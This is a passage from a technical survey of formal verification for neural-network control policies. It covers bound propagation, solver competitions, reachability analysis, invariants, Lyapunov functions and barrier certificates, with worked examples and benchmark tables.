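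The two approaches also make opposite errors. A run that enters a trap and repeats a state exactly is a real counterexample in the simulator, but even a thousand successful runs can miss a trap. A sound cell map can prove that a basin contains no trap, but it may report a recurrent node where there is only a slow trajectory, as it did for the acrobot. It therefore makes sense to search for traps with random runs first, then apply the cell map to the region where they found none. Turning that second step into a proof still requires a bound on where the states in each cell can go, calculated from the network's weights and the environment's equations instead of from sampled runs.

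## Checking the network and bounding the states it can reach

Once training is over, a network is a fixed formula, so a computer can work out what it does over a whole range of inputs without sampling them. The simplest such calculation covers a single decision. An engineer chooses a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a solver either finds an input in the region that produces a forbidden output or proves that there is none. This check leaves out the environment, which the engineer must include when using the solver's answers to calculate which states the closed loop can reach.

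### Three bounds on a two-neuron network

In the one-dimensional example, the policy's two-unit network computes

u = 0.5 − relu(0.8s + 0.5) + relu(0.8s − 0.5)

Suppose the motor overheats if the network ever outputs a push above 0.6. The largest possible push is 0.5, so no state between −2 and 2 can make the network exceed that limit, but a solver has to establish this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation finds a range for each unit's output. As s goes from −2 to 2, the first unit's output stays between 0 and 2.1 and the second's between 0 and 1.1. The largest u these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0 + 1.1 = 1.6. This bound is sound but too loose to settle the question, because it assumes that the first unit is off, which requires s to be below −0.625, while the second is at its maximum, which requires s to be 2.

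Linear bound propagation avoids some of this by keeping s in the formula. Over a range that includes 0, the graph of relu lies below the straight line that joins its two end points, and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For the second unit, the upper line is 0.275s + 0.55. For the first unit, a lower line with slope 0.34 is 0.275s + 0.17. Substituting these lines gives

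u ≤ 0.5 − (0.275s + 0.17) + (0.275s + 0.55) = 0.88.

The terms in s cancel, so the bound is much better than 1.6. It is still above 0.6, and no other slope for the lower line improves it.

Branch-and-bound now splits the problem in two. If the second unit is off, then u = 0.5 − relu(0.8s + 0.5), which is at most 0.5. If the second unit is on, then s is at least 0.625, so the first unit is on too and u is exactly −0.5. Neither case allows a push above 0.6, so the proof is complete.

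A constraint solver treats every unit from the start as either on, with its output equal to its input, or off, with an output of 0. Once the solver fixes all these choices, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which it can solve quickly. If the motor's limit were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the solver would return a counterexample such as s = −1, where the push is 0.5.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

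Two units have four on/off patterns, and 300 units have more than 10⁹⁰. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes neural network verification as an NP-complete problem. Membership in NP is useful because, if a violating input exists, its on/off pattern is a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

The other half is that a network can encode any logic puzzle. Take a formula built from clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Give each variable a network input between 0 and 1. The expression

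1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is then 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A second expression, x − relu(2x − 1), is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out values in between. So a solver that could quickly decide whether the network can output 1 for every clause and 0 for every variable could also quickly solve every such puzzle. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

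This result covers the worst case. Over a small input region, most units are always on or always off, so the solver has to split only the others. The difficulty therefore depends on the width of the region as well as the size of the network.

### What the best solvers can handle

Developers of these solvers compare them every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools from eleven teams, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 contest had 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none if it ran out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

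The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines automatically. The runner-up was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four tools that were more elaborate.

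| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | help to prove that controllers are safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | avoid mid-air collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | classify images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | classify large images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

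Results on the largest network make the tools look more capable than they are, because some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are cut-down versions that classify only about 60% of images correctly. The transformer benchmark also excludes every question that a simple attack or a simple bound could answer, so a tool's success rate there doesn't estimate its success rate on ordinary questions.

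Control policies are small by these standards. The Delft racing drone's network is about the size of an ACAS Xu network, and the table-tennis robot Ace has 4.5 million weights, which is within the range of network sizes listed in the table. For such policies, network size may be less of an obstacle than the width of the input region and the lack of a model of the environment.

The scores are also an imperfect check on the verifiers, since nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, uses sampling to declare properties proved, and its own developer calls those results unsound. Rounding errors also make checking harder near the boundary of a property.

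### Mapping every unsafe input

A counterexample is one input where the policy makes a bad decision, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy needs to know all such inputs. Finding them all is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues describe finding the exact set as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

Their survey compares an exact method with three approximate ones on VCAS, a network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters), while the approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe set in seconds or less. The next table gives each approximate method's running time and the share of the unsafe set it found, on VCAS and three other tasks.

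| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP uses linear bounds, and everything it marked as unsafe was unsafe. The other two methods also use random samples, which makes them faster but leaves an error of up to 0.5%.

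Maps like these show where a policy needs more training, but they omit between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe inputs, so they can't prove that the rest of the input space is safe. A safety proof needs a map that contains every unsafe input, even if it also contains some safe ones. Marzari and colleagues list methods that compute such outer bounds, but note that these methods don't scale well to large policies.

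Even an exact map covers only single decisions. In the one-dimensional example, the policy never pushes away from the goal, but it still crashes from some starting states.

### Sound decisions that end in a collision

The best-known case of this problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally relied on a very large table of advice, and researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate an early prototype of the table. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

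In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a constraint solver called Reluplex and proved several properties of these networks, which have been a standard test for solvers ever since. One property was that when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network outputs an instruction to turn strongly right. But each property covers only one instruction at one moment, so no list of such properties establishes that the aircraft never collide.

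In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the closed loop by working backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every instruction at once, and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters in which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision. The result applies to networks that imitate an early prototype, not to the collision-avoidance systems that aircraft carry today.

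*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (May 2026) shows how much the safety of single decisions can differ from the safety of whole runs. He, Huang and colleagues trained policies to drive a wheeled robot between obstacles, using methods that included their own, VIA, which concentrates on the worst 10% of episodes. For each state along recorded runs, they then calculated a guaranteed bound on the speeds and turns the policy could choose if every sensor value were off by up to 0.01. A state passes if nine actions sampled from within this bound all keep the robot clear of obstacles until its next decision. The "safety rate" is the share of states that pass.

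| Policy | Runs that end in a collision | Safety rate, all states | Safety rate, collision runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety constraint | 15.0% | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| RCPO, limits the average cost | 4.0% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| VIA in simulation | 1.7% | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| VIA on a real robot | 8.0% | 99.2% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues conclude that their check detects risks that average cost does not, because RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate. Their own figures weaken this conclusion. TD3 has a higher safety rate than RCPO although it collides almost four times as often. When VIA moved from the simulator to the real robot, its collision rate rose almost fivefold but its safety rate stayed the same. The paper treats the steady safety rate as evidence that the safety margins carried over, but the rise in collisions shows that the safety rate is a poor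 guide to collisions.

This is partly because most states in any run are far from obstacles and pass easily. Even in simulated runs where VIA crashed, more than 94% of the states passed. The check also looks only one decision ahead, so a robot can pass at every step while driving into a position it cannot escape. He et al. state that only the bounds on the actions are guaranteed, and that the collision check is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. The calculation took 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads and required networks with layers of just 26 units.

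### Following every state at once

To prove a property of whole runs, a program has to carry a set of states forward through the closed loop. The reachable set is the set of states the loop can be in after k steps, and an over-approximation is a computed set guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, do this with cells, like the Morse graphs of the previous section. The difference is that their program doesn't estimate a Lipschitz constant from simulated runs. It calculates every bound:

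1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell, have a network solver find every action that the policy might choose somewhere in it.
3. For each of these actions, use the equations of motion to bound where the cell's states can be one step later, and enlarge the bound to allow for disturbances.
4. Mark every cell that the bound touches as reachable, and repeat from the marked cells.

They tested this on the car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Their network has five hidden layers of 30 units and imitates a policy they had computed by dynamic programming. If the bound for a cell outside the goal touches the cell itself, the method can't rule out that the car stays there forever, so they split such cells until none remained. This took 341,523 cells, packed most densely where the car moves slowly.

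A solver called ReluVal found the possible actions for all cells in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, or about 16 hours. Julian and Kochenderfer also tried 100 random samples per cell, which took 173 seconds and missed a possible action in one of the more than 340,000 cells. That omission would have invalidated the proof.

Once the actions were known, following the cells forward took only a few seconds. The reachable set shrank until it contained only the goal, which proves that the car gets out of the valley from every position and speed. The proof still holds if a disturbance adds or removes up to a quarter of the engine's full force at every step.

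### How a bound can grow while the true set shrinks

Cells are affordable for two state variables but not for twenty, so most tools follow one set, or a few sets, instead of a whole grid. The difficulty is then to keep the set from growing. Take the starts between 1 and 1.5 in the one-dimensional example, all of which reach the goal, and suppose a solver gives the exact range of pushes for any range of states. The obvious method adds the two ranges at each step:

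new range = 1.2 × (range of s) + (range of u)

The first two steps are exact, because the policy pushes with 0.5 from every state in the range. After the second step the range is 0.34 to 1.06, and the pushes run from 0.27 to 0.5. The method then combines the lowest state with the strongest push, which gives −0.09, and the highest state with the weakest push, which gives 1.00. Neither combination can occur, because the policy pushes weakly only when the state is close to the goal.

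| Step | Separate ranges for s and u | Linear formula with a remainder | True set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 to 1.06 | 0.34 to 1.06 | 0.34 to 1.06 |
| 3 | −0.09 to 1.00 | −0.002 to 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.77 |
| 4 | −0.61 to 1.27 | −0.10 to 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| 5 | −1.23 to 2.02 | −0.04 to 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| 6 | −1.98 to 2.92 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| 7 | −2.87 to 4.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

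At step 7 the computed range includes the crash at 4, although every true state is within 0.03 of the goal. Near the goal, the correct rule is 1.2s − 0.8s = 0.4s, so the true set loses 60% of its width at every step. With separate ranges, the widths of the two terms add instead of cancelling, so the computed set doubles in width at every step. The network solver introduces no error here, and the excess width comes entirely from treating the push as independent of the state.

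Splitting the starting range helps only modestly. With 1,000 equal pieces, each starts 1,000 times narrower, but about ten doublings cancel that reduction. The first piece reaches the crash at step 17 instead of step 7.

A better remedy is to write every quantity as a formula in the starting state. Let s(0) = 1.25 + 0.25z, where z is between −1 and 1. Then s(1) = 1 + 0.3z and s(2) = 0.7 + 0.36z, both exactly. Over the range of s(2) the policy has a kink at 0.625, so no straight line fits it perfectly, but it stays within 0.069 of the line u = −0.233 − 0.317s. Substituting this line gives

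s(3) = 0.385 + 0.318z, with an error of at most 0.069 either way.

This formula, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error, is called a Taylor model. The polynomial here is only a straight line, but it captures how the push gets stronger as the state moves away from the goal. When the calculation continues in the third column of the table, the computed set shrinks along with the true one. He and colleagues used Taylor models in the same way to bound their robot's actions, but only for a single decision.

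Star sets avoid the error. A star set is also a linear formula in z, but with linear conditions on which values of z are allowed. Where the policy has a kink, the program cuts the set there and continues with both parts. Two cuts are enough in this example, because all the states are then within 0.625 of the goal. The resulting three pieces reproduce the last column of the table exactly. In a larger network, each uncertain unit can double the number of pieces at every step, so tools based on star sets also offer approximate versions that cut less often.

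### Benchmarks for closed loops

Marzari and colleagues write that multi-step verification lacks standardized benchmarks. That is true for deep reinforcement learning policies, but the ARCH workshop has maintained a set of closed-loop problems for neural controllers since 2019. Sasaki and colleagues report on the workshop's 2026 competition, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. The competition had one tool fewer than in 2025 and reused that year's problems, while VNN-COMP is growing. The organisers don't rank the tools. The table describes three of the problems.

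| Problem | State variables | Decisions covered | Width of the starting region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 50, in 5 s | 20 m for the car ahead, 1 m for the car behind |
| Steady a cart by swinging a weight, first controller | 4 | 20, in 20 s | 0.1 in each variable |
| The same cart, two other controllers | 4 | 10, in 5 s | 0.02 to 0.03 in each variable |
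| Drive a unicycle-like vehicle to a target | 4 | 50, in 10 s | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in angle and speed |

These networks are small. Several have three to five layers of about 20 units, and the one for the vehicle has a single hidden layer of 500 units. In all three problems, the controllers came from model predictive control, not reinforcement learning. The physics runs in continuous time between decisions, so a tool has to bound the solution of a differential equation as well as the output of a network.

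All four tools combine the techniques described above. CROWN-Reach joins linear bounds on the network to Taylor models of the physics, and splits the starting region when the result is too loose. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes, which are box-like sets with slanted sides, for the network. CORA uses a curved version of zonotopes. It also looks for counterexamples by random simulation. When it finds one, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors and isn't a proof. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different closed loop.

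Another of the problems puts VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, in a closed loop. VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine instructions every second. It has a separate network for each previous instruction, so the state must include the last instruction as well as the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time left before the aircraft meet. The pilot may also choose among several accelerations that comply with an instruction. A proof has to cover all of these choices, whereas the properties Reluplex proved for ACAS Xu cover one instruction at a time.

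The starting regions are very small compared with the range of situations a real vehicle would meet. If each proof for the unicycle covered a region of the size in the table, a floor of 10 by 10 metres would need 40,000 regions for position alone, and about 25 million to include every heading, all at a single speed. Each proof would also cover only ten seconds of motion.

### Proofs with no time limit

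A specification usually requires safety forever, and a program can't compute infinitely many reachable sets. It can instead look for an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it enters. In the table for the one-dimensional example, the linear formula gives a range of −0.10 to 0.43 at step 4 and −0.04 to 0.17 at step 5, so the step 5 range lies inside the step 4 range. Every state in the step 4 range is close enough to the goal for the rule s′ = 0.4s to apply, so no run can leave that range after entering it. Five steps of calculation are therefore enough to prove safety for unlimited time.

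This conclusion could never be drawn from the exact sets in the last column. Their lower end moves closer to 0 at each step without reaching it, so each set contains states that no earlier set contained. An over-approximation must therefore be tight enough to exclude the unsafe states but loose enough that a step eventually adds no new states.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, present what they describe as the first method to prove this kind of safety for neural networks that control dynamical systems. It works as follows:

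1. Choose a template, a fixed list of directions in which to measure the set of states.
2. For each action, consider the current states in which the network might choose it. Use a constraint solver to find how far the next states can extend in each direction of the template.
3. Enclose the next states in the polyhedron that these limits define.
4. Stop with a proof if the new polyhedra lie inside the earlier ones and none of them touches an unsafe state. Stop without an answer if one does touch an unsafe state. Otherwise return to step 2.

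The choice of template decides whether the method succeeds. In one task, an agent controls a car that must follow another at a safe distance. With boxes, which record the limits of each variable separately, the computed set soon included collisions. With octagons, which also record sums and differences of variables, the set excluded collisions but kept growing, because both cars reach new positions on the road at every step. Bacci and colleagues then designed a template that records the gap between the cars and their relative speed but ignores their positions on the road, and with it the set stopped growing.

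They trained agents with PPO and gave each proof 300 seconds.

| Task | Agents proved safe | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Follow a car, exact measurements | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Follow a car, measurements off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |

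These agents have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, so they are comparable in size to the network that flies the Delft drone. The pole's equations of motion are nonlinear, and the method replaces them with a table of guaranteed ranges. Bacci and colleagues removed the usual limit on the cart's position for this task, so the proofs cover the pole's angle but allow the cart to roll any distance.

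When the measurements are slightly wrong, the number of agents proved safe drops from 20 to 5. This doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe, because the method is sound but incomplete. An agent without a proof may be unsafe, or its computed set may have been too loose, or the 300 seconds may have run out. Measurement errors both enlarge the sets and make the agents' task harder, and nobody has separated the two effects by looking for actual collisions among the other 17 agents.

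The published numbers for this task also conflict with the 20 proofs. The car in front drives at 28 metres per second. The agent's car starts 30 to 50 metres behind at 36 metres per second, and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. Even at full braking, it gains 8²/2 = 32 metres on the car in front before their speeds match, so from the shortest starting gap it must crash whatever the agent does. A sound method could not have proved any agent safe from there. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the starting positions or the braking rate, but anyone who wanted to rely on the proofs would first have to check in the code which model they cover.

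## Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A reachability tool follows a set of states forward until the set stops growing. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that doesn't require following states forward. It assigns every state a number, like the height of a point on a hillside. If every step of the closed loop lowers this number, the state must end up at the bottom, whatever route it takes. It is enough to check one step from each state, because the same argument then applies to the next step.

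### What each kind of function proves

Let the goal be the state 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop s′ = f(s) in a region around the goal if

V(0) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region,

V(f(s)) < V(s) for every s ≠ 0 in the region.

The decrease usually holds only near the goal, so one looks for a level ρ such that both conditions hold wherever V(s) < ρ. Along a run that starts below this level, V keeps falling and so stays below ρ. Since V can't go below 0, its values approach a limit. If f is continuous and the region is bounded, that limit must be 0, because otherwise the run would keep coming close to a non-goal state where V doesn't fall, which the decrease condition rules out. So every state with V(s) < ρ lies in the goal's basin of attraction.

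In the one-dimensional example, V = s² works:

- If 0 < |s| ≤ 0.625, the next state is 0.4s, so V drops to 16% of its value.
- If 0.625 < s < 2.5, the next state is 1.2s − 0.5. This is positive and smaller than s by 0.2(2.5 − s), so V falls. Negative states mirror this.
- At s = 2.5 the next state is 2.5 again. V stays at 6.25, so the second condition fails. Further out V rises, for example from 9 to 9.61 when the state moves from 3 to 3.1.

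With ρ = 6.25, this proves that every start strictly between −2.5 and 2.5 reaches the goal, and that interval is exactly the true basin. The cell map in the previous sections used 80 cells and still left the starts between 2.3 and 2.7 undecided. But the result depends on choosing a good V. Suppose V is s² for positive states and 4s² for negative ones. This V also falls at every step inside the basin, but with ρ = 6.25 the proof covers only the starts between −1.25 and 2.5.

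A barrier certificate proves safety without proving that the agent gets anywhere. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, state three conditions for a function B, where λ is a constant above 0 and at most 1:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed start,

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state,

B(f(s)) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) for every state.

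If B is zero or negative now, the last condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step, and so at every later step. The run therefore can never reach an unsafe state.

The last condition is stricter than necessary for this argument. In the one-dimensional example, a crashed agent stays at 4, so the condition requires B(4) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(4), which is false for any positive B(4). No function can therefore satisfy all three conditions in this example, even though the starts in [−2, 2] are safe. Requiring only that B(f(s)) ≤ 0 wherever B(s) ≤ 0 is enough, and B = s² − 6.25 then proves safety for every start from −2.5 to 2.5. This includes 2.5 itself, where the agent neither crashes nor reaches the goal. The same B also works for the chaotic version of the example, where the policy pushes much harder near the goal. That version has no Lyapunov function for the goal, because the runs never settle.

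A reach-while-avoid certificate combines the two. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require a function V with a lower bound and constants α > β and ε > 0 such that

V(s) ≤ β for every allowed start,

V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state,

V(s) − V(f(s)) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal region with V(s) ≤ β.

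V can't fall by ε forever, so the run must enter the goal region. It can't pass through an unsafe state on the way because V would have to rise. In the one-dimensional example, let the allowed starts be [−2, 2] and the goal region be everything within 0.5 of 0. Then V = s² satisfies the conditions with β = 4, α = 16 and ε = 0.21. This proves that every run reaches the goal region within 18 steps, although the slowest run takes only 8.

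The conditions don't constrain states inside the goal region, so they don't rule out a run that reaches the goal and then enters an unsafe state. Mandal and colleagues' formal definition of the task requires safety at all times, but their certificate proves it only until the first arrival. This is enough for a docking spacecraft, whose task ends on arrival.

### Learning the function from counterexamples

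A stable closed loop normally has a Lyapunov function, but no general method finds it. Researchers long searched among polynomials, which can fail even for simple systems. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a system of two short equations whose runs all converge to the origin, although it has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Neural networks can take many more shapes, so recent work trains one to act as V:

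1. Sample states and train the network until it satisfies the conditions at all of them. The training loss adds up the violations, for instance max(0, V(f(s)) − V(s)).
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data, often with some states close to it, and return to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop. The network is now a certificate.

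This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Its advantage is that the solver has to analyse only one step of the closed loop. Without a certificate, the solver would need a copy of the policy for every step, and Zhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a check took up to 50 minutes for seven steps.

Step 1 can end with zero loss even though V is wrong. In the one-dimensional example, suppose someone claims that V = s² falls everywhere within 2.55 of the goal, except at the goal itself, and checks the 51 states from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. V falls at 48 of them and stays the same at −2.5, 0 and 2.5, so the loss is zero. But from 2.52 the state moves to 2.524, and V rises. A solver would return a state like this one. Further training of V could not remove the violation, because a run from 2.52 ends in a crash, so the claim has to cover a smaller region or the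 policy has to change.

False candidates with zero loss are common in practice. Mandal and colleagues always trained to zero loss before they called the solver. For the smallest starting region they tabulated, the loop took 3 to 10 rounds, so the solver rejected 2 to 9 candidates that fitted every training point.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function built from rectified linear units is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving a property of a single network's outputs. Their program makes the check easier by cutting the region along the network's kinks. Within each piece, the candidate function V is linear, so its lowest value lies at a corner, and testing the corners shows whether V is positive. The slope of V is also constant within each piece, so the system's dynamics are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. In their example,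 a candidate with eight units cuts the region into 16 pieces and violates a condition in ten of them.

### Training the controller and its Lyapunov function together

If V can change during training, so can the policy. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train both at once and require V to fall by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

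V(f(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s)

This also proves how quickly the agent converges, but it can shrink the region that the proof covers. With V = s² in the one-dimensional example, the proof covers only starts within about 2.43 of the goal when κ = 0.01, and within about 1.98 when κ = 0.1.

Earlier methods checked the decrease over a whole box of states, then kept only the largest region V(s) < ρ that fits inside the box. If V is the squared distance to the goal, this region is a ball, which fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 8% in six. These methods also required V to fall in the corners, where the final proof did not apply. Yang and colleagues instead use the solver to show that, for every state in the box, either V(s) ≥ ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state stays in the box. The proved region can then extend to the sides of the box. In the lopsided version of the one-dimensional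 example, with a box from −2.49 to 2.49, a high enough ρ and a small enough κ, it covers the whole box again.

Their other change saves computing time. Previous teams called a slow solver in every round of training. Yang and colleagues instead find counterexamples with gradient steps, much like the attacks on image classifiers described earlier, and call the solver α,β-CROWN only after training. They run it several times to find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

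| System | What the controller observes | Dimensions in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle and speed | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

When the controller can't observe the full state, a second network estimates it, and the proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the state. The proof for the pendulum therefore covers four dimensions instead of two. The pendulum's motor can supply only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, while earlier studies allowed more than eight times that torque, which makes the task far easier. The proof for the quadrotor with lidar assumes noiseless measurements and exact equations of motion, so the only uncertainties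 are where the quadrotor starts and how wrong the first estimate is.

The reliability of a mathematical certificate depends on the software that checks it. Yang and colleagues also found that the program behind an earlier result had skipped part of the region it was supposed to check. After they corrected the program, it could no longer verify its six-dimensional aircraft model.

### A spacecraft that has to dock

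Mandal and colleagues tested reach-while-avoid certificates on a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the equations of motion are linear. The spacecraft must reach a small square around its target and never exceed a speed limit, which is about 0.2 metres per second near the target and rises slightly with distance.

They first trained ordinary agents of several sizes with PPO and ran each from 4,000 random starts within 10 metres of the target in each direction.

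| Hidden layers | Runs that kept to the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 units | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 2 of 8 units | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 2 of 16 units | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 of 32 units | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 2 of 64 units | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 4 of 64 units | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 2 of 200 units | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Almost every agent learned to dock, but an agent's size had no clear relation to whether it kept to the speed limit. For the proofs, the team chose a policy with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30, the smallest sizes for which the loop finished in reasonable time. The loop retrained the policy along with the certificate, and the solver Marabou searched for violations.

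With plain certificates, the loop succeeded in only one of 25 trials (five for each of five starting regions, with 12 hours per trial), and that was for the smallest region. The team then added a step they call filtering, which sets V to −10 inside the goal region and to 1.2 inside the unsafe region, and uses the network only for the states in between. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so the network has less to learn and the solver has less to check. Filtered certificates succeeded in all five trials for starts within 2 metres of the target along each axis and in two of five for starts within 3 metres. The trials for 4 and 5 metres ran out of time.

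To go further, the team combined certificates in stages:

1. Train and verify a policy that takes the spacecraft from a small region to the dock.
2. Train and verify another policy for a larger starting region. Its goal is to reach any state from which the first certificate already guarantees docking.
3. Repeat with larger and larger regions.
4. In flight, start with the policy for the spacecraft's current region, and hand over to the next policy inwards each time the spacecraft reaches that policy's guaranteed region.

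| Starts within | Stages | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 h |
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 h |
| 4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 5 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.7 h |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 h |

The success counts are for the last stage, and the times assume the fastest of the five trials at every earlier stage. Even so, staging clearly works, since the five-stage version covers 13 times the area of the largest region a single certificate could handle.

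The guarantee is weaker on timing. V has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so under the proof docking could take ten million steps for every unit by which V can fall. Ordinary agents of a similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps. Guaranteeing that the spacecraft docks before its fuel runs out would require a larger ε. The original benchmark also starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away, and the 11-metre square covers less than 1% of that starting area.

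### Looking several steps ahead

The distance to the target doesn't work as V, because a spacecraft that is drifting away has to brake before it can return, so the distance first grows. A companion study, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), therefore used k-induction, which examines k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state instead of a single step. The team set out to prove that after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least ε. Speed can't fall below zero, so a spacecraft that satisfies this everywhere must at some point move closer to the target. To keep the formulas piecewise linear, the team measured distance as |x| + |y|, and speed in the same way.

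The original agent, with two layers of 256 units, failed this test. From some starting points it moved steadily away from the target for a long time before turning around, so the solver found counterexamples for every k it tried. The team then cut the layers to 20 units, started training runs within 5 metres instead of 150, rewarded progress in the same |x| + |y| distance that the proof uses, and stopped giving the agent its own speed and the speed limit as separate inputs. The new agent flew almost straight to the target.

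Marabou proved the property for the new agent in all 71 subregions of a square that extends 25 metres from the target in each direction. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median subregion took 1.8 seconds and the slowest 72 minutes.

This doesn't prove that the spacecraft docks, because a craft that moves closer once may drift away again. Mandal and colleagues leave the missing step to future work. The check also covers only positions inside the square and speeds of at most 0.2 metres per second along each axis. A spacecraft near the edge can drift out of the square, but the argument works only if the property holds at every state the spacecraft visits.

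The same study reports three attempts that failed. The team first followed sets of states forward from the start, but never obtained a set that fitted inside the goal region. When they worked backwards from the goal, they struggled to compute large enough sets of earlier states. They also divided the state space into cells and looked for loops in the resulting graph, a method much like the Morse graphs described earlier. Loops remained and became longer as the cells got smaller, so the team could not rule out that the spacecraft circles forever. These results come from one benchmark, but they show why a function that only has to decrease can succeed where tightly enclosing every trajectory is not feasible.

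### Why the value function is not enough

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network that looks like a candidate for V. The value function estimates the total discounted reward from each state, or the total discounted cost if the designer states the task in costs. Let ℓ(s) be the cost of one step and J(s) the discounted cost of the whole run from s. Then J(s) = ℓ(s) + γ·J(s′), which rearranges to

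J(s′) − J(s) = ((1 − γ)·J(s) − ℓ(s)) / γ.

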